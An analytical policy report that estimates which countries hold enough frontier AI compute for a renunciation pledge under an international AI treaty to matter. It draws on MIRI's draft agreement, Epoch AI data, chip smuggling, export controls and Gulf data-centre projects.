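# Which States Have Frontier AI Capacity Whose Renunciation Would Matter

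## What a renunciation pledge asks and when it matters

In proposals for international control of artificial intelligence (AI), a renunciation pledge is a state's binding promise that neither it nor anyone under its jurisdiction will develop AI above an agreed limit. The pledge concerns frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached so far, a level that rises every year. Advocates fear that much more capable systems could escape human control, destabilize relations between states or help terrorists build weapons. They also doubt that any country will hold back while its rivals continue.

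Companies produce frontier models through training runs, in which thousands of specialised chips adjust a model's internal numbers, called parameters, until it performs well. Running the finished model for users is a separate process that uses the same kind of chip. "Compute" means the computing power used for both, and the size of a training run is measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations.

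Any government can sign a renunciation pledge, but few have a frontier developer to restrain. Of the AI compute sold since 2022, 72 per cent has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, according to *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection from the research group Epoch AI. It is unclear whether signing would require the other 190 or so states to give anything up, or whether it would change what anyone builds.

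### A worked text

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned of human extinction through AI, published a complete draft treaty in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles with a commentary on each, and defines superintelligence as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Scher and colleagues concede that governments do not yet have the will to sign, and they call their own numbers best guesses, but the draft is specific enough to show what a state would give up.

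The central rule bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. The limit is 10^23 FLOP for further training of a finished model, chiefly one that predates the agreement. Many older models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. States can't recall those copies, but they can still stop people from making large modifications to them. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must open its code and data to review, use only techniques on an approved list, and wait for written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Runs below 10^22 FLOP don't require permission.

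Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limited the number of training operations instead. Their threshold of 10^24 FLOP is low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that they placed near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times that much. By their estimate, 50 to 100 models had already passed the threshold by the middle of that year. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft puts about 30 models above 10^25, beginning with OpenAI's GPT-4. Scher and colleagues want a low threshold because better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability roughly threefold each year. After two years at that rate, a 10^24 FLOP run could produce a model as capable as one that takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP today.

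A second set of rules covers chips. The rules measure computing power in H100-equivalents, each equal to the power of one H100, an AI chip from the American company Nvidia. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, states must bring every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents into a declared facility that inspectors can enter. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Owners keep their chips, and large data centres can stay where they are, but operators must switch off any chips whose use inspectors cannot verify.

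The draft would also affect states that have never trained a large model. Inspectors would track new AI chips from the factory onwards, and members would need the consent of the agreement's governing council to sell chipmaking equipment, even to each other. They would normally refuse to sell chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members. Another article restricts research into better general-purpose training methods, training spread across many small sites, and faster AI chips or better ways to make them. A country with a chip designer or a strong university group in machine learning could therefore have to give up substantial work that a pledge limiting only the size of training runs would allow.

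The United States and China lead the agreement as the only initial members of its Executive Council, which decides by consensus and holds a veto over the technical body that runs inspections. According to the commentary, the council might later admit states with particular leverage over AI. Until then, the two countries can amend the agreement between themselves and approve new limits proposed by the technical body, so every other signatory would accept limits that two foreign governments can tighten.

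Much would stay legal. People could keep using existing models, such as the 2025 versions of ChatGPT, and factories could keep making AI chips under supervision. Work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars could continue, and the technical body could license training runs above 10^24 FLOP for these purposes. A country whose AI industry builds products on other people's models would lose little at signing, but it would later miss out on the better models it had been counting on.

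### From a limit to a number of chips

To see which states a limit touches, one has to turn FLOP into hardware. The size of a training run is a product of four quantities:

FLOP = chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that a real run achieves, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. With 35 per cent utilisation and a run of 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, one chip delivers

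10^15 × 0.35 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.7 × 10^21 FLOP.

Dividing 10^24 by that figure gives about 370 chips. Each tenfold rise in the limit multiplies the number of chips by ten. The prices below are scaled up from the $500,000 that 16 H100s cost in 2025, and exclude buildings, networking and electricity.

| Limit (FLOP) | H100-equivalents for a 90-day run | Rough price of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 370 | $12 million |
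| 10^25 | 3,700 | $120 million |
| 10^26 | 37,000 | $1.2 billion |
| 10^27 | 370,000 | $12 billion |

A modest national research budget could cover the top row, but only a handful of companies could reach the bottom row. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At the settings above, that fleet would pass 10^27 FLOP in about 20 days if it did nothing else, though the chips also serve users and run experiments.

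The chip counts are accurate to within a factor of about three. A developer that runs for a year can reach 10^24 FLOP with about 90 chips. Scher and colleagues assume 50 per cent utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs about twice as fast as 16-bit, so about 130 chips suffice for 90 days. Their assumptions also explain the cluster rule, since sixteen H100s would need a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring starts, and two years to reach the ban at 10^24.

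A smaller ambiguity in published chip counts is the definition of an H100-equivalent. The draft agreement uses 16-bit speed, whereas Epoch AI uses 8-bit speed where a chip supports it. A chip that cannot do 8-bit arithmetic therefore counts for about half as much on Epoch AI's scale as on the draft's.

A limit fixed in FLOP also becomes outdated as AI compute grows. Epoch AI reports that the compute used in frontier training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, though data on closed models has been sparse since early 2025. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled during 2025. If the limit stays constant, frontier training runs exceed it by more each year, while more countries acquire enough chips to break it.

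### Cost to the state, effect on the world

Two tests decide whether a pledge matters, and they measure different things.

The cost test covers what a state would lose by signing. This includes the work that would have to stop, the money already spent on chips and buildings, any income from hosting foreign data centres, and the option to enter the field later. That option is hard to value, and the exit terms of the MIRI draft make giving it up a greater loss. A state that wants to leave must give a year's notice and, during that year, hand over or disable its larger chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. After leaving, it remains exposed to what the draft calls protective actions, which range from sabotage by hacking to military strikes on AI hardware.

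The effect test looks at everyone else. A pledge has an effect if it removes a frontier developer, computing power that such a developer uses, or an input that developers need. The size of the effect depends on substitutes. If a developer can rent the same capacity in the next country, a host state's promise moves the training run without preventing it. (A host state is one whose territory holds AI data centres used mainly by foreign companies.)

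Suppose a middle power, a state of real economic weight that is neither the United States nor China, has spent $120 million on 3,700 chips to train a model in its own language at 10^25 FLOP. A ban at 10^24 would end the project, waste the money and break up the team. That is a large sacrifice, but it would have almost no effect on frontier development, because the model would have trailed the frontier, no leading developer rents the machine, and the country makes nothing that others need. Supplier states, whose firms make something that AI chips cannot be made without, can be in the opposite position. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. A Dutch promise to withhold them would eventually affect every frontier developer, even if no laboratory in the Netherlands had to cancel a training run. Any cost would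 come from lost ASML sales, and would depend on which customers the company could still serve.

A costless pledge is one that stops nothing the state does or has funded plans to do. The definition excludes the option to enter the field later, because every state has that option in some form and no pledge would otherwise qualify. Funded plans include a data centre that a government has paid for but not finished, but not an announcement without money behind it. The label does not measure a pledge's effect, and whether it applies depends on the pledge's terms. For example, a state with 200 chips and no plans for more gives up nothing under a 10^24 limit on ordinary training runs, but the MIRI cluster rule would still put inspectors in its machine room.

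The result of the effect test can change over time. Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but no one else was bound, they think the next closest developer would catch up, probably within a couple of years. These estimates are loose, but the reasoning behind them seems right. While the two leaders are racing, a promise from a state that trails them has little effect unless that state hosts or supplies one of them. Once both have stopped, the same promise begins to protect the deal, because the main threat to it is then a developer two years behind.

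### Four meanings of "a country's compute"

Both tests require a figure for how much compute a country has, which can be measured in four different ways. One can count the chips within its borders, the chips its companies own, the chips its developers use, or the chips it can cut off access to.

Location is the usual measure, and it has a firm legal basis. Under the territorial principle of international law, a state may regulate what happens within its borders, so a host state's pledge would bind every data centre there, whoever owns it. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes a rival basis, the nationality principle, which lets a state regulate its own companies abroad. Two states can therefore claim authority over the same data centre. According to the paper, which government prevails depends on its power to enforce, the company's cooperation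 and existing agreements. For research, the MIRI draft tries to address this by making every state involved responsible. If a company in one state hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third, all three states must prevent the banned work.

AI compute is distributed more unevenly by ownership than by location. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Some of it is outside the United States. Richardson and colleagues searched 193 countries for existing or planned data centre projects outside the United States and had found 775 by the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated 18 per cent of these projects by number but 48 per cent by investment value. The value figure is rough because the researchers used money as a proxy for computing power, had poor data on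 China, and could not identify an operator for projects worth 36 per cent of the total. Among projects with a known operator, the American share by value is three quarters.

Government programmes have done little to change this. Nvidia uses the term "sovereign AI" for computing projects that governments outside the United States back in their national interest. These projects made up around 15 per cent of its AI sales in 2025, but Epoch AI found that companies, rather than states, seem to own most of the resulting hardware.

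Neither map shows who uses the chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that location doesn't show this, because customers can use many of the machines remotely through cloud services. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, own very few of the chips they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent a whole data centre in Tennessee, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from its competitor xAI.

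How chips are used is the measure most relevant to the effect test and the hardest to observe. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that the five best-equipped frontier developers had less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest was used for other work, such as choosing advertisements and running smaller companies' models. A country could therefore shut down many chips without reducing any frontier developer's supply.

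Even fewer states can cut off the supply of chips. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and the United States controls exports of the most advanced ones. It widened those controls on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the change, suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips bound for data centres, in any country, that provide significant compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned customers there. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that issued the rule, said it was meant to stop restricted users from remotely accessing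 chips they cannot import (BIS, 2026). Licences work best on future shipments, and for chips already installed abroad, Richardson and colleagues see more leverage in the American companies that operate them.

All four meanings can apply to a single data centre. For example, a Chinese developer might rent a data centre in Malaysia that a Singaporean company owns and has filled with Nvidia chips. A Malaysian pledge would bar large training runs there. A Chinese pledge would bind the developer in Malaysia and wherever else it rents. The United States could block the next shipment of chips with or without a pledge from any state.

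## The United States and China

### Shares of the world's AI compute

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026, using customs records, that 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. The estimate includes the chips that China makes for itself. The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) explains in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that trade data work for this purpose because factories in Taiwan package almost all advanced AI chips, so most of them appear in export statistics on their way to a buyer. China has about 18 per cent of the chips by number, but its share of compute is smaller because export controls leave it with less powerful ones. The American share is rising, and reached 78 per cent of the compute acquired in the first half of 2026.

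In an older survey, Epoch AI put about three quarters of the performance of the world's AI clusters in the United States and 15 per cent in China as of May 2025. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* describes the survey data, which cover more than 500 machines that researchers found in public sources. The survey misses unannounced machines, whose chips customs records can pick up. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used the survey data, warns that the Chinese figures are lower bounds because China discloses so little. A fuller count might therefore have raised China's share, yet the customs estimate is lower. Its later date probably explains part of the difference, since American purchases have grown faster than Chinese ones.

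Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly 3 per cent of the world's stock and a third of China's. The world total has to be inferred from these figures, which imply about 22 million H100-equivalents worldwide and about 2 million in China, or 9 per cent, which fits the customs estimate.

All other states together had 18 per cent, or about 4 million H100-equivalents, at the end of 2025. American companies own a good part of that, since they operate many of the largest data centres abroad. The world total has grown a great deal since. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* gives an average of 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At those rates the world total would reach between 57 and 73 million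 H100-equivalents by the end of 2026.

### Installed and announced capacity

Some country rankings give very different numbers because they count promised chips along with those in operation. One 2025 ranking lists 39.7 million H100-equivalents for the United States and more than 23 million for the United Arab Emirates. Each figure exceeds the 22 million the world had at the end of that year.

The Emirati figure probably comes from the planned projects in Epoch AI's cluster table. The table lists a campus in Abu Dhabi at 20 million H100-equivalents, due in 2030, and the Stargate UAE project at 2.5 million, due in 2029. Epoch AI describes these numbers as very rough guesses based on the stated power supply. Stargate UAE is also part of the larger campus, so adding the two may count the same chips twice. The American entries include a rumoured Meta campus, also at 20 million, which Epoch AI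 considers unlikely to be built as described.

Growth may since have made the American total roughly right. If the United States holds 72 per cent of a world stock of 57 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, it has about 41 million. There has been no similar growth in the Emirates, where the largest projects are still years from completion. Money already committed to such a project makes a pledge more expensive, but forbidding the use of chips that don't yet exist changes only what might happen later.

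### The size of a frontier run

Leading developers seldom disclose how much compute they use for a training run, so the size of a frontier run in late 2026 has to be inferred. GPT-4's training run passed 10^25 FLOP in 2023. Growth of four- to fivefold a year over the next three and a half years would put a frontier run at between 1.3 × 10^27 and 2.8 × 10^27 FLOP.

Comparing hardware gives a similar number. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest is now Colossus 2, a site in Tennessee owned by SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives the Huawei site's capacity as 81,000 H100-equivalents, so Colossus 2 would have about 1.2 million. The table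 shows how much computation each site could do in a 90-day run at 35 per cent utilisation, the settings used earlier for a single chip.

| Site | Date | H100-equivalents | FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Papillion | August 2024 | 80,000 | 2 × 10^26 |
| Colossus 1 | February 2025 | 200,000 | 5 × 10^26 |
| Amazon, New Carlisle | June 2025 | 300,000 | 8 × 10^26 |
| Colossus 2 | November 2026 | 1.2 million | 3 × 10^27 |
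| Huawei, Horinger | November 2026 | 81,000 | 2 × 10^26 |
| Huawei, Horinger (projected) | early 2028 | 141,000 | 4 × 10^26 |

A frontier training run in late 2026 therefore probably uses between 1 × 10^27 and 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Either end of that range could be wrong by a factor of three, because a company may use much of a site's computing power to serve users, or may link several sites for one run. Even the lower figure is a thousand times the limit in the MIRI draft.

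Horinger has reached the size that the largest American site had more than two years earlier. Epoch AI projects that in early 2028 it will still be smaller than Colossus 1 was in February 2025. A run of 10^27 FLOP there would take more than a year. China may have larger sites that outsiders have not identified, but finishing that run in 90 days would take 370,000 H100-equivalents, almost a fifth of all the compute China had at the end of 2025.

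### The developers and the gap between them

In the United States, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make the strongest models. Meta and SpaceX also have enough hardware to train at the same scale. China's leading developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes Qwen) and Moonshot (which makes Kimi). They probably train with considerably less hardware. According to Brookings, an American think tank, export controls and limited capital constrain them. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Google's parent, Alphabet, together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026.

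The gap in capability is much smaller than the gap in hardware. Brookings puts the best Chinese models "several months or more" behind the American ones. The technology commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI*, estimates three to six months, and expects the lead to grow to nine as Washington and the American companies close off three sources of help: smuggled chips, chips rented abroad, and distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a better one. These estimates compare models on tests, and models with similar scores can differ more in the work they can do.

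A pledge with a limit of 10^27 FLOP would stop the largest American training runs and perhaps no Chinese ones, even though Chinese models are only months behind. American negotiators would be unlikely to accept that. A limit of 10^25 FLOP would bind the leading developers in both countries, but it would also cover many smaller companies elsewhere.

### What either state would give up

American companies have bought most of the world's AI chips in the expectation of developing better models, and a pledge with a strict limit would end that development. They would not lose the whole investment, because the same chips can run existing models for paying users. Their losses would depend on how long customers stayed content with those models.

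China has less revenue at stake than the United States. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 per cent of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. But China has spent heavily on a domestic industry that a pledge would restrict. Horinger alone has cost an estimated $6.4 billion, and Epoch AI projects that its cost will reach $13.3 billion by early 2028. A pledge that both countries signed would also leave China with the weaker existing models, but it would end a contest in which American companies are outspending Chinese ones many times over.

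No other country rivals the United States and China on the effect test. In *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, Poleg added up the estimated training compute of frontier models in an Epoch AI database and found that the two countries account for nearly all of it as of August 2026. The database is a selection of notable models, and many of its figures are estimates, but errors of the usual size would not bring a third country near them. An American pledge would stop the developers who set the frontier, and a Chinese pledge would stop the only ones close enough to overtake them within a year.

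### Smuggled and rented chips

These national totals do not show how much China's developers depend on chips that pass through, or stay in, other countries. If they depend on these chips heavily, the claim that only two states matter is weaker, because a third country could affect which models China can train.

The estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents rests on two calculations. For the first, Epoch AI collected indictments and press investigations of chip smuggling. The allegations add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, about half of them from one case, in which American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. Epoch AI then assumed that investigators detect between 10 and 80 per cent of the trade, which produces a median of 530,000. The second calculation multiplies the number of sellers inside China by how much each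 one sells, which gives 700,000.

The combined range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, smugglers would have supplied most of China's AI compute. Much of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate, which nobody can observe. Two earlier estimates, from the Center for a New American Security and the newsletter ChinaTalk, together give 452,000, well within the range.

More recent evidence suggests that the trade continued to grow. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), written for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, says that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. An H100 with its share of a server and cooling draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so that much power would run about a million of them, and newer chips do more work per watt. The paper's public evidence is that China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan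 as Taiwan reports to China. The two figures can differ because China records where a product was made, while Taiwan records where it was sent. Ordinary servers account for some of the difference. Because prices on some routes average $350,000 to $450,000 a unit, *No Red Flags* argues that many of the machines contain AI chips. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found a similar mismatch on one of these routes in 2024 and 2025.

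Smuggled chips may not be useful for a frontier training run, which needs many thousands of chips in one network. One vendor told the New York Times in 2024 that companies ordered 200 to 300 chips from him at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. The Supermicro case involved far larger quantities, but it is unclear how many of those chips are now in one network.

Renting chips abroad has been simpler, and until recently it was generally legal. A Chinese company could use Nvidia chips in a foreign data centre without importing any, and neither the customs shares nor the smuggling estimate would count them as Chinese. In August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that an American agency was mapping these arrangements after the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 drew attention to them.

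In *Recursive Self-Denial*, a set of scenarios from December 2026, the American research firm Rhodium Group expects the United States to have about six times as much compute in 2027 as Chinese companies can use, wherever the chips are. If Washington stopped smuggling and unlicensed rental, and withdrew export licences for Nvidia's H200 chip, the ratio would rise to twelve, which means China's supply would fall by about half. This is a projection and doesn't separate the effects of the three channels, but it suggests that Chinese developers rely heavily on foreign chips.

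Chinese factories cannot easily replace Nvidia's chips. Since official Nvidia exports paused, Huawei has become the leading source of computing power in China, according to Epoch AI, although this ranking is based on rated speeds and Huawei's chips may perform worse in practice. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, and around 1 per cent in 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China could supply in 2028, it would produce only about 11 per cent as much compute as Nvidia, because each of its chips is slower.

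The American rule of 19 November 2026 directly restricts the rental channel. Morrison Foerster explains that it applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 750 H100s. Data centres already above it have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule should put frontier runs out of reach for a Chinese tenant who complies. It would still allow a run of about 2 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, twice the limit in the MIRI draft, so it could not replace a strict pledge. It also leaves a gap within the United States, where, as Nanos and colleagues point out, Chinese companies may legally build data centres and use them from abroad.

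### If only one of them signs

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued for slowing down, but not for renunciation. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes outside evaluators inside AI companies, then limits on the pace of progress among democracies, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments as far as verification allows. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China and keep its export controls in the meantime. Anthropic would benefit commercially from controls on its Chinese competitors, which is a reason for caution but doesn't make his argument wrong.

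In *The Race to What?*, a reply to the September essay, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard argues that a small advantage in models need not bring military dominance, because manufacturing, energy and alliances also count. If he is right, an American pledge without China would be less dangerous than its opponents suppose, though it could still fail to prevent the systems it is meant to prevent.

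How badly a pledge by the United States alone would fail depends on what happens after China catches up, which Scher and colleagues guess would take around six months. By then, Chinese developers would have no newer American models to distil. They would also have a fraction of the compute that American companies are using now, so they would probably push the frontier forward more slowly. The pledge could therefore buy some time. Much of that benefit would disappear if Nvidia, with fewer customers at home, won permission to sell its best chips to China.

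Opponents of tighter controls, including Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argue that such controls only hasten China's self-reliance. In Rhodium Group's scenario of strict enforcement, the American advantage in 2030 is 17-fold if Chinese chipmaking expands slowly and fivefold if it expands quickly. Epoch AI's work on Huawei makes slow expansion look more likely, at least until 2028.

If China made a pledge and the United States did not, the frontier would keep advancing, because the leading developers are American. The pledge would end the supply of new Chinese open-weight models, which many companies in other countries build on. Its main effect might be political, because it would remove the reason American advocates of slowing down most often give for not stopping. So far the two governments have agreed on much less. Amodei mentions steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

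If China stayed outside an agreement, the countries through which Chinese companies get access to Nvidia chips would become much more important. A state with no AI developer of its own could limit how much those companies train by refusing to rent them data-centre capacity or by checking where imported servers go. American export licences already encourage these measures, so a promise to take them would add most where the host country can see who is using the chips and the US government cannot.

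## The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The largest AI campuses announced outside the United States and China are in the Gulf. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is building one with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, plans more than 6 gigawatts. Both countries are counting mainly on American tenants to use the chips. They also train their own models, but on a much smaller scale, so the effect of a pledge would depend heavily on whether it also covered the tenants' models.

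### The campus in Abu Dhabi

President Trump and the Emirati president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled the UAE–US AI Campus in May 2025. G42, an AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, is building it. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the two countries reserved the computing power for American "hyperscalers" (the largest cloud companies) and approved cloud providers. The announcement emphasised that nearly half of the world's population lives within 3,200 kilometres of the campus and would get fast responses from models running there, though distance from users hardly matters for training. At full capacity, the campus could draw as much power as a quarter of current Emirati demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*.

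Stargate UAE is the first gigawatt of the campus. G42 is building it for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* names G42 as the likely owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user. The first phase has two buildings totaling 200 megawatts.

The opening date has slipped. The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025) reported a promise that the 200 megawatts would be ready by September 2026. By June 2026 the target was the end of the year, according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026). In late October G42 still expected to start in 2026 but gave no date, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). Epoch AI's entry for the site, updated on 23 November, lists zero megawatts in operation and projects 200 for December.

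That zero is partly guesswork, because Epoch AI's latest satellite image of the site is a year old. The Emirati ambassador in Washington said in Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE* that chips have been reaching the country since May. Some of them could already be running. The best estimate for early December 2026 is still that none or very little of Stargate's 200 megawatts is in service. That estimate excludes other computing capacity. G42's cloud business, Core42, already rents out AI chips, and Amazon has run data centres in the country for years.

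### Humain's 6 gigawatts

Humain belongs to the Public Investment Fund, the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, and the oil company Aramco holds a 49 per cent stake. In September 2026 Humain was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors and described its plan for more than 6 gigawatts of data centre capacity as on schedule, according to *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) in the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah. Later that month MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026) reported that Humain had chosen a contractor for the basic infrastructure of its data centre campus. At this early stage, much of the design usually remains open.

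Individual contracts are far smaller than the plan. In October 2026 Humain announced an expansion with Nvidia of up to 84 megawatts, or about 27,000 chips. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) breaks it into three parts:

- 14 megawatts of Nvidia's B300 chips, about 6,000 of them, with installation due to begin in the last quarter of 2026;
- 50 megawatts of the newer Vera Rubin chips for an unnamed American customer, due in June 2027;
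- 20 megawatts of Vera Rubin chips for Humain's own cloud service, due in July or August 2027.

Both Vera Rubin projects still depended on final agreements. Elsewhere, MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reported that Humain and the developer DataVolt have begun work on the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5-gigawatt campus at Oxagon on the Red Sea. Eastmoney's *HUMAIN与DataVolt扩大合作 启动沙特AI数据中心建设* (2026) gives 2028 as the expected opening. A further 100 megawatts in Riyadh had only reached the tender stage in October, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026).

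These three projects total 284 megawatts, less than 5 per cent of 6 gigawatts, and most of that is still to be built. Humain's total installed capacity is hard to determine, but the size of its purchases suggests tens of megawatts. Its borrowing is consistent with that estimate. In November it signed two loans worth up to $667 million with the National Infrastructure Fund, a Saudi state lender. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) explains that $293 million will buy chips for about 25 megawatts, while $373 million will pay for grid connections that could supply a gigawatt. Saudi Arabia is therefore securing electricity well ahead of chips.

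The table shows the training runs that the main projects could support, again assuming 90 days at 35 per cent utilisation. The Stargate figures are Epoch AI's. The Humain estimates count a B300 as 2.5 H100s and assume that Vera Rubin systems provide 2,200 H100-equivalents per megawatt, the density that Epoch AI's projection implies for the later phases of Stargate UAE.

| Project | Expected | H100-equivalents | FLOP in 90 days |
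|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, first 200 MW | December 2026 | 253,000 | 7 × 10^26 |
| Stargate UAE, full 1 GW | January 2028 | 2.0 million | 5.5 × 10^27 |
| Humain, B300 chips | from late 2026 | 15,000 | 4 × 10^25 |
| Humain, for the American customer | June 2027 | 110,000 | 3 × 10^26 |
| Humain, for its own cloud | mid-2027 | 44,000 | 1 × 10^26 |

The first phase of Stargate UAE would have slightly too little compute for a frontier run in late 2026. The full gigawatt would have more than enough for one, but it arrives in 2028, when runs will be larger. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, written in late 2025, projects that the largest run two years later will use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents if trends hold. The full Stargate UAE site could supply most of the chips for such a run if OpenAI used it for nothing else.

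### Who uses the chips and who can withhold them

The May 2025 agreement gave the US government considerable influence over Emirati computing. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres in return for Nvidia chips. SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East* puts the Emirati quota at 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, of which G42 keeps a fifth and American companies get the rest. The first export licences, in October 2025, went to American customers such as Oracle for projects in the UAE, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025).

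The two Gulf companies, G42 and Humain, received their own authorisations a month later. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allowed each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips (GB300s). Both had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the department didn't specify in the announcement, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) monitors their compliance.

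At two and a half H100s per chip, each authorisation comes to nearly 90,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than Huawei's whole data centre at Horinger. Filling the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE takes about 100,000 GB300s, so G42's authorisation would have covered only around a third of them. The rest had to come through American companies or under further permission from Washington.

In July 2026 the United States loosened its controls further, for the UAE alone. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) keeps the general licence requirement for AI chips but exempts Emirati government agencies, G42, Core42 and eight American companies (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI). State-owned corporations don't count as government agencies. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company that backs AI projects, still needs licences,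 although BIS intends to look favourably on its applications. Saudi Arabia has no comparable exemption, so Humain still needs licences.

The exemption for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless they become American companies by then or apply again. The eight American companies have no such deadline. Covington's legal guide *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) adds that separate rules on users and uses still apply to everyone on the list, so exporters need a licence if, for example, the chips are for a company with headquarters in China. Chinese developers therefore already had only a narrow route to Nvidia chips through the Emirates before Washington tightened its rules on remote access in November.

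Political opposition could also end the exemption early. Domino Theory's *Nvidia's AI Chips Finding New Customers* reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the exemption as soon as the Commerce Department announced it. She cited concerns that technology might leak to China, and alleged that the Emirati royal behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49 per cent of a Trump crypto company.

The United States can stop new chip shipments to either Gulf state at any time. It has less power over chips already in place, but American operators subject to American law will run most of those in Stargate UAE. If G42 became an American company, the United States could also claim authority over its chips under the nationality principle.

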